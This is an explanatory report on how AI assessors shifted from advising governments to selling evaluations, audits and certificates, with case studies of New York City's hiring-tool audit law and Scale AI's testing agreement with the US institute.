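# How AI Evaluation Firms Moved from Advising Governments to Selling Assessments

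## What AI assessors do and how they began by advising governments

AI assessors are outside organisations that evaluate, audit or certify artificial intelligence systems or the companies that develop them. They include non-profit research groups, start-ups, consultancies and certification firms. Developers also test their own products, but they have a commercial stake in good results and keep confidential much of the information outsiders would need to check those results.

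Many assessors first became known for helping governments. They answered official consultations, joined government consortia, sat on the committees that draft technical standards and built tests for public institutes. Some now sell assessments, certificates and safety tools to companies, including the companies whose systems they judge. This raises the questions of how far outsiders can believe a judgement that the judged company has paid for, and whether they can compare results from different assessors. The shift is partial, since many leading evaluators are non-profits, some refuse developers' money, and several still advise governments.

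### The terms, with a hospital as the example

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms.

An evaluation tests what the chatbot can do or tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, described its main methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and they apply easily to the hospital. An automated test gives the chatbot many case histories and grades its answers against a rubric that doctors wrote. An agent evaluation gives the chatbot tools, such as a mock patient-records system, and measures whether it can finish a multi-step task. In expert red teaming, clinicians spend hours trying to get the chatbot to give dangerous advice. An uplift study compares doctors who have the chatbot with doctors who have only an internet search. The methods differ widely in cost and in what they prove, and the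 institute cautions against strong claims based on automated tests alone.

An audit checks a system or its developer against stated claims, rules or criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. If the developer claims that it tested the chatbot on patients of all ages and that it keeps no records of their questions, an auditor reads the test logs, inspects the data systems, interviews staff and reports whether the claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, separates evaluation (measuring a property) from verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) and treats an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process that can draw on both. Assurance is the broader work of giving the hospital justified confidence in the chatbot by any of these means.

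Certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a named standard. The chatbot's developer might hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. That certificate covers the company's procedures, so a chatbot from a certified company can still miss a heart attack. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that a certifier is fit to certify. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government's test, as quoted by the compliance-software firm ISMS.online, is whether an organisation can do such work "competently, impartially, and consistently". In the autumn of 2025 UKAS was still developing its accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital that relies on both accreditation and certification therefore has assurance about the certifier and the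 developer's procedures, but possibly none about the chatbot's diagnoses.

Standards specialists have older terms for this work. They call testing, certification and accreditation forms of conformity assessment, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as showing whether something fulfils specified requirements. They also classify assessors by their relationship to the product. A developer testing its own chatbot is doing first-party work, while a hospital testing the chatbot before buying it is doing second-party work. A third party, according to Electropedia's entry *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), is independent both of whoever provides the object and of user interests in it. The entry leaves the criteria for independence to other standards. In AI, people use "third party" more loosely for any assessor outside the developer, regardless of who pays the assessor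 or how much it hopes for another contract.

The older vocabulary also assumes that someone has specified the requirements, but few exist for the most capable, or "frontier", models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that technical standards for frontier capability tests are lacking and that assessors design and analyse their studies differently, so their results are hard to compare.

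### The public institutes and standards bodies

The UK institute dates its work from November 2023 and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" on 14 February 2025. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, which depend on goodwill. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, weeks after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review.

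The Biden administration set up the American counterpart as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in mid-2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Documents from before that autumn call the centre CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which says it produces voluntary guidelines and supports voluntary international standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit includes voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers.

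*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and no one in the federal government or at the frontier developers has a legal duty to heed it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that in November it had no permanent leader and an allocation of $10 million a year. CAISI still puts draft guidance out for comment, and NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. But because the centre is small and publishes little, it leaves more of the testing to private evaluators.

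Nine countries and the European Commission coordinate such institutes through a network they launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement was about advancing AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government announced Britain as its coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names within about ten months.

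Standards committees are the other public outlet for assessors' advice. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its electrical counterpart, publish joint standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. National standards bodies take part through technical committees, and other organisations join in liaison, as ISO (2020) explains in the foreword to its conformity-assessment vocabulary. Experts therefore cannot simply join on their own. A separate committee, CASCO, is responsible for conformity assessment, which governs how certifiers work.

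### What advising involved and what it brought

Answering consultations is the easiest way for an assessor to advise a government. In a typical request, opened in December 2026, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate the uplift that AI gives its users. Anyone can read the draft, so an assessor gains little private knowledge from replying, but it may gain influence. A firm that runs uplift studies would like NIST's recommended practice to resemble its own.

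Closed meetings offer firms more information. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held a roundtable with assurance providers on the skills that AI auditors need, for its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to develop a market in outside assurance. The roadmap considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms as ways to raise quality. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government chose to begin with individuals and left the other two for later. A provider at the roundtable could at least see that training and professional registration were being considered before its competitors read about them. The providers also had services to sell. ICAEW (2025), the accountants' professional body, noted that firms were already offering third-party AI assurance in Britain when the department consulted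 them.

Consortia give AI assessors useful contacts. NIST announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with about 200 members and later counted about 280. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) lists state and local governments, non-profits and large technology companies among them, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. A small assessor that joined therefore shared a membership list with regulators and potential customers. Since a reorganisation in May 2026, the consortium has had six task groups. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), one of them writes "zero drafts", early texts of testing standards that NIST gives to private standards bodies, so members can influence a standard before the formal committee meets.

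The reputation that comes with membership deserves less weight. Under the 2026 call, NIST selects members with relevant technical capabilities on a first-come, first-served basis, so membership is a poor guide to quality. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* also reports that the agency had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. An assessor can truthfully advertise its membership, but a hospital has no way to find out what the assessor did in the consortium.

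Working on standards committees takes more patience, but it gives participants close knowledge of requirements that others will later have to meet. Someone who argued over a clause of a management standard knows what evidence would satisfy it, and can sell that knowledge both to companies preparing for a certificate and to certifiers who need trained auditors. Committee work also gives participants credibility, since the finished standard carries ISO's name rather than any firm's.

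Building tests under contract comes closest to an ordinary business. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways of developing tests. A public institute can write its tests alone, which protects classified information and independence but is expensive and does nothing to support outside suppliers. It can write them jointly with contractors, who might supply the biology questions or work out which capabilities would make an attack possible. Institutes or developers can give grants to third parties, which leaves room for experiment but weakens quality control. Or developers can write the tests themselves, which creates a conflict of interest. Joint work gives the contractor income, insight into how the institute thinks about danger and sometimes access to classified material. A firm that has helped write a government's test also has a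 good argument for running a developer's. Some partners are non-profits, such as OpenMined, which made a research agreement with CAISI in March 2026 to develop ways of evaluating AI without exposing confidential data.

Governments helped their advisers become vendors. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies accredit third-party evaluators, publish tools for them and broker their dealings with AI companies, in the hope of creating a self-sustaining market. The British government adopted much the same aim. An earlier plan from DSIT promised to raise both demand for assurance and its supply, and the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) referred to "creating a world-leading AI assurance market". The trade association techUK now leads the industry advisory group of the consortium that came out of the roadmap. Thurnherr and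 colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposal, an evaluator that needs steady business from AI companies has a reason to produce results those companies like.

### What assessors sell

Pre-release tests are the product closest to the institutes' own work. A developer gives the assessor access to an unreleased model, usually for days or a few weeks, and the assessor reports what the model can do in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. The findings often appear in the developer's system card, the report it publishes with a new model. The Frontier Model Forum lists three things developers want from outsiders: confirmation of their own results, robustness (a fresh test using the assessor's own methods) and supplementation (extra expertise or staff). Supplementation is legitimate work and may make a model safer, but it is closer to supplying staff than to judging the model. If a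 developer writes in its system card only that an outside firm "tested" the model, readers cannot tell which of the three it bought.

Audits of whole companies are rarer. The full frontier auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose, with deep access to confidential information, did not exist when they surveyed the field in December 2025. Conventional security audits did exist, and some leading developers buy them. In the newest variant, assessors work inside the developer. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would have access like that of its employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* calls this arrangement the first of its kind.

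Certificates suit customers who want a document to show to a purchasing department. Before it changed its name, the UK institute judged the science too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Certifiers have gone ahead largely by certifying how an organisation is managed instead.

All of these describe a model only on the day it is tested, but developers often change their systems afterwards. Monitoring tools address this by continuing to check the model. One early example that Brundage and colleagues mention, stampr-AI, looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of a model that customers use over the internet. The hospital would want to know if the chatbot it approved in March had changed by June.

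In most of these sales, the developer picks the seller. The British institute is not a vendor, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) overstates the case when it says that safety claims rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. But the institute also sees an unreleased model only when the developer agrees.

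### The size and make-up of the field

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to assess the safety of frontier AI. When they counted, METR, a non-profit that tests how well models act on their own, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK institute was larger than both combined, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Most of the private evaluators were non-profits, and the money came from philanthropy and payments by developers. Several of these researchers work for organisations in the count, including METR and Apollo, so they know the field first-hand and have an interest in its growth.

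Most evaluators specialise. SecureBio covers biological risks, Transluce examines models' internal workings, and FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test safeguards. In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. They were Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs, all of which are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

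Later figures suggest that the field is still small. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for laws that would give private assessors a formal role, told NPR in the autumn of 2026 that it consisted of a few dozen organisations worldwide. That figure can't be compared with the earlier headcount to show growth, because the two measure different things. Neither seems to include the accountants, consultants and certifiers who sell assurance for ordinary business software. Changes in public funding are easier to see. The British government announced a further £120 million for its institute in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In November, Associated Press put the American centre's annual budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

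Governments now also advise assessors on how to test AI models. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the international network presented its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators.

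### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | New York City adopts a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools |
| November 2023 | The UK begins to build its AI Safety Institute |
| February 2024 | NIST announces its AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| November 2024 | Nine countries and the European Commission launch the international network of institutes |
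| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| Mid-2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| September 2025 | The UK publishes its roadmap for a third-party assurance market |
| December 2025 | Eight organisations found the AI Evaluator Forum; the international network drops "safety" from its name |
| January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Auditing* |
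| May 2026 | CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; NIST renames and reorganises its consortium |
| June 2026 | The Trump administration stops CAISI from publishing model assessments |
| September 2026 | Anthropic announces embedded evaluators from Accenture; six AI companies sign a voluntary White House accord that includes work with outside auditors or evaluators |
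| October 2026 | The UK announces £120 million more for its institute |
| By November 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| December 2026 | NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies is open for comment |

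## New York City's hiring-tool law and the first market for required AI audits

Most outside assessment of AI is voluntary, but on 5 July 2023 New York City began requiring employers that used certain hiring software to obtain yearly audits of it for race and sex bias. This was the first such requirement for commercial software anywhere, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The City Council had passed the measure, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, in November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned that December. The detailed rules took until April 2023. Audit firms commented on the drafts, and at least two of them went on to sell audits under the final version.

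### Which tools count and who can audit them

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, classify or recommend candidates, if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. Whether a tool is covered usually depends on the word "substantially". Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

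A bank that uses CV-ranking software to pick the fifty highest-ranked applicants for interviews, and considers nothing else, needs an audit. Another bank that licenses the same software does not need one if it tells recruiters to weigh the ranking equally with experience and references.

The law applies to employers and employment agencies. Tool vendors have no obligation, because most are based outside the city's jurisdiction, though some buy audits anyway to reassure customers. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people with no recorded race or sex. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the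 tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. It disqualifies anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But it requires no licence, training or accreditation, and it allows the auditee-pays model, in which the employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

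### The impact ratio, with numbers

The audit itself is mostly division. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each group the tool advanced, then compares each share with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In the department's example, the tool advanced 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, the highest rate of any racial group. It advanced 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for every combination of sex and race.

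When a group is small, a single result can change its ratio substantially. In the same example, the tool advanced seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 against white men. If it had advanced one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one, but the summary must still include the group's numbers and a reason for the omission. This avoids some statistical noise but disadvantages people in small groups. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

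For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1.0, or perfect equality, even if the 20 highest scores all belonged to men and the employer interviewed only those 20.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance confirms employers need not act on the results. Readers usually compare the ratio with 0.8, a number taken from the "four-fifths rule". Under this rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a lower ratio as evidence of disparate impact, meaning a discriminatory effect whether or not anyone intended it. Whether a ratio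 is above or below 0.8 does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination.

The law sets no pass mark, and the city doesn't penalize employers for a bad ratio, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use one in a discrimination claim. In April 2025 the federal government told its agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but that December New York State wrote such claims into its human rights law.

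### What the audit firms asked for

The department published draft rules in September and December 2022 and took comments on both. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed the 46 second-round comments, including some they had written. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, seven from developers of hiring systems and four from audit firms. Vendors and hiring platforms mostly complained that the law was too broad, while civil society groups feared that employers would evade it. The audit firms supported independent auditing, a service they sold.

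BABL AI, an audit firm in Iowa City, left the fullest record. In a January 2023 letter, *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021* (Brown, 2023), its chief executive praised the tighter independence test but called the bar for "substantially assist" excessively high. In the firm's experience, recruiters almost always saw other information alongside the tool's score, so employers could claim exemption for the products the law was meant to cover. BABL AI asked the department to delete its narrow definition of the phrase, broaden its description of which software counted, and require audits of scoring tools to disclose the number of applicants.

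The department kept the narrow definition. BABL AI had asked it to delete the description of covered software, but the department widened the description instead. It also required the applicant numbers. Holistic AI, another audit firm, also commented on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. It raised the problem of small samples and warned that scores bunched in two clusters could make the test for scoring tools misleading. The final rule added the 2% exclusion but still used the median.

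Both firms then sold audits under these rules. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Holistic AI had produced 20% of the 44 reports and BABL AI 16%, so two firms that had commented on the rules wrote more than a third of them. DCI Consulting Group also produced 20%. It does not appear among the comments on the department's page, but that page holds only 19 of the 46 comments that Groves and colleagues counted.

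A wider law would have brought BABL AI more customers, but it would also have covered more job applicants, and a law firm that represents workers made much the same request, so this was not simply a case of firms writing rules for their own profit. The audit firms also lost on the point that mattered most to the size of the market. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions, and some of their interviewees said that large employers had too.

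Nobody settled who was competent to audit. In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the US Chamber of Commerce pointed out that third-party audits had no universal standards or certifications, and argued for a looser independence test for that reason. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, instead wanted the city to set professional standards for auditors. The department rejected the looser test and set no professional standards.

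### What employers published

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's perspective. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Through these searches and a follow-up survey, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs and may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

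These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law or evading it, "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

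Only nine of the 386 ratios in those early reports fell below 0.8. In a larger, later set of 116 audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The second result makes the first less reassuring, though both can be right, because a single report often has dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53%.

Missing data makes the audits' ratios less reliable. In 83% of the 116 audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the ratios could move by assigning all the missing people to one group at a time. The same method can be applied to the department's own example, which leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio for Black applicants would drop from 0.84 to 0.51 if the tool had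 rejected them all, or rise to 1.27 if it had advanced them all. Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, compared with 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

The audits were not comparable either, even though the city set a fixed formula. The formula compares each group with the most-selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did because auditors had chosen different comparison groups. The rule also allows auditors to pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of a given employer's own hiring was in its audit. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rule left open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to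 collect and how to interpret it.

### Why the results were weak, and how far auditors were to blame

Part of the explanation is the law's narrow scope. Some tools fall outside the definition even when everyone applies it honestly, because recruiters give other information as much weight as the tool's output. The auditors are least to blame for this, since BABL AI had predicted it in writing, but it did affect their business. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024, and several described clients who first asked whether the audit was worth paying for. Two participants said that wider advice on responsible AI was more lucrative than an audit, which a client might buy once a year or only once.

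Advising companies complicates an auditor's independence. The interviewees did four kinds of work: preparing companies for an audit, conducting it, recommending fixes, and certifying that someone else had done an audit properly. Some firms did more than one. Two interviewees insisted that an auditor should never advise and declined to call themselves auditors for that reason, while another saw no conflict. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but the city's rule has no explicit equivalent.

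A separate problem is that employers decide whether to acknowledge that the law covers their tools, even when a tool plainly meets the definition, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision. Employers also decide whether to publish their audits. Several audit providers told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues describe one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the researchers could not establish why. The theoretical maximum fine for hiding a result is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more.

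The public record is therefore a poor guide to auditors' honesty. If employers withhold unfavourable reports, the published ones will look favourable even when every auditor was strict. Interviewees said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Withholding reports would also protect a lenient auditor. One firm declared that tools had "passed" its standards, although the law has no pass mark and most applicants' demographic data was missing in some of those audits. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit that the firm had marked as a fail. Outsiders cannot tell whether the firm graded generously or its clients kept their failures private.

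Enforcement is weak, and researchers have raised questions about the auditors' own conduct. Some audits used "test data", which the rule permits when an employer has too little hiring history. Gerchick and colleagues found cases where the auditor had used random numbers in place of applicants' scores. If every group's scores come from the same random draw, the groups will look roughly equal no matter what the tool does. Groves and colleagues heard of auditors who guessed race and gender from names, which the city prohibits, and of a client with no gender data that assumed half its applicants were women. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave the best result, but denied ever doing so.

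The city rarely checked whether employers were complying with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read complaint files and called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that most of the calls never reached the department and that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Both write for DCI, which sells the audits the law requires and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

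The Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies whose audits the department had already checked. The department had found little wrong, but the staff identified 17 potential violations, including problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The 32 names came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had published something, so this part of the review excluded employers that had posted nothing.

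Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but seldom uses it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that a lack of resources limited it to answering complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including stronger reviews of audits. It declined to search proactively for violators or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

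Better enforcement would catch invented gender breakdowns and auditors with a stake in their client. It would not fix most of the flaws Gerchick and colleagues found, because only a small subset appeared to break the rules. The law allows pooled data, missing demographics and the median test, so an honest auditor can follow the rules exactly and still produce a report that gives little evidence of whether an employer's hiring is fair.

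### The defence of the law as a first step

An interviewee who helps companies prepare for audits told Groves and colleagues that the law was like a first pancake: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." In *Code & conduct*, a separate report on the same interviews, Groves (2024) concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. But Groves also credits the law with providing a standardised test, which few areas of AI auditing have, and reports that some clients adopted better data practices because of it.

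Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is within companies. To commission an audit, an employer has to find out which tools it uses, measure what they do and decide whether it needs them. One employer in their survey had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. This may help or hurt applicants, since nobody audits the human recruiters who replace the tools.

The law also created an auditing business, which has spread to software. Eleven auditors appear in Gerchick and colleagues' data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance. They studied the published audits to design it. They criticise the city's requirements on data, metrics and the range of groups covered, while selling a product that meets those requirements.

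The better argument for the law is that it made the auditors' work public. Because employers had to post their results, researchers could count the missing applicants and spot the random scores. They still spent hundreds of hours looking for reports, since the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to require a public repository, use a standard machine-readable format and preserve earlier audits. Those changes would cost little and let outsiders compare auditors' work. Wright and colleagues would go further by setting a minimum acceptable ratio and defining the tools covered by their purpose, so that employers could no longer escape the law through how they describe their hiring process.

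## Scale AI and its testing agreement with the US government

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI to assess AI models, but developers did not have to use it. New York City, by contrast, had required audits and let employers choose the auditor. Scale AI, a San Francisco company, earned most of its money by selling training data to the developers whose models it would test. In June 2025 Meta, one of those developers, bought nearly half of the company.

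### The February 2025 agreement

Scale announced the agreement on 10 February 2025. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale was the first outside evaluator the institute had authorised to assess models on its behalf.

Scale's research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), would develop the criteria jointly with the institute. A developer of any size could then have Scale test its model. The developer could keep the results to itself or send them to the American institute and its foreign counterparts, so that one round of testing would serve several governments.

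The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale AI compared them to college readiness tests. Such tests measure a model's ability but show much less about whether it would help someone build a weapon. Scale also told developers that they could use what they learned to improve a model's performance before release. That service is useful, but it is closer to product development than to an audit.

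The option to keep results private would probably skew the institute's sample toward favorable results, as with New York's unpublished audits. The institute planned to use the data to inform standards and policy, so any bias could carry over into those.

The largest developers could already have their models tested by the institute directly. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and it had since published joint evaluations with its British counterpart, including NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Scale's offer was therefore new mainly to smaller developers that had no such agreement.

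### A vendor that became an adviser

Scale was a vendor first, so it does not fit the usual path from advising governments to selling assessments. It was founded in 2016 to label data. When it announced its lab in Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023), it was already calling itself the leading test and evaluation partner for frontier AI companies. It had signed the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments two months earlier, and it later joined the NIST consortium.

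Scale's clearest testing credential before 2025 was a one-year contract with the Department of Defense. In February 2024 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired Scale to work out how to test language models for military uses, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024), Scale and people inside the department would write prompts and reference answers, which would go through several layers of review until each answer was as good as one expected from a person in the military. Scale would keep these "holdout" questions away from the models, test existing models on them, and write short documents explaining where each model worked best. The department wanted eventually to receive a warning when a model was operating outside the areas in which it had been tested.

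The Pentagon was paying to learn about products it might use, so it had good reason to want to hear about their flaws. Under the 2025 agreement, Scale's client would be the developer, which is ambivalent about unfavorable results.

Most of Scale's income came from developers. After a model's initial training, developers refine it with examples that people have written or graded, and Scale supplied those people, from historians to scientists with doctorates. A single annotation could cost as much as $100. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, citing unnamed sources, and Google's share at about $150 million, or roughly 17%.

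Selling training data creates a conflict of interest beyond the ordinary one of being paid by the company under assessment. If Scale sold a developer the examples used to teach a model mathematics and then tested the model's mathematics, a high score would make its own data look effective. A low score could also bring Scale work, because its sales page for evaluations offers custom tests that find specific weaknesses, "enabling precise improvements via new training data". New York's hiring rule disqualifies an auditor that helped develop the tool being audited. A similar rule for frontier models could have barred Scale from assessing many of its customers' products.

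### A new mission and a new shareholder

The institute became CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would assess foreign systems for hidden flaws. Scale's work could still fit this remit, though testing mathematics and general reasoning no longer obviously did.

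Nine days later, Scale announced Meta's investment. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. According to Scale AI's *Founder, Alexandr Wang, Joins Meta to Work on AI Efforts* (2025), the deal valued the company at more than $29 billion and would "substantially expand" its commercial relationship with Meta.

Reports differ on how much Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships* uses an early figure of $14.8 billion. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, gave $14.3 billion for 49%, which implies a value of about $29.2 billion for the whole company and matches Scale's own valuation. Meta recorded $13.79 billion as an equity investment in its accounts for the second quarter of 2025, but described this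 as only part of what it had paid, which is consistent with $14.3 billion. The same accounting note calls the stake a "non-voting minority" and gives no percentage.

Meta also told investors that it did not have significant influence over Scale's operations. That is an accounting judgement, and Meta's lack of votes supports it. But Meta was a growing customer of Scale, and one of Meta's senior employees sat on Scale's board.

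In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) defended Scale, writing that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information, that Wang would take no part in daily management, and that directors would recuse themselves where interests conflicted. These are sensible protections against leaks, but they offer less assurance that Scale would publish a damaging result about its largest outside investor or grade that investor's competitors fairly.

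### How the other customers reacted

Customers worried mainly about leaks, since they often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta's rivals feared exposing their research plans. Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 but now planned to leave. Microsoft was backing away and xAI was looking to leave, according to the same report.

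OpenAI is a weaker example of a customer that left Scale because of Meta's investment. Just after the announcement, its finance chief said OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Within days, a spokesperson confirmed to Metz that OpenAI was phasing out the work, but said this had begun before Meta invested, because OpenAI needed more specialised data. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

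A company that no longer trusted Scale with its training data was also unlikely to send it an unreleased model to test.

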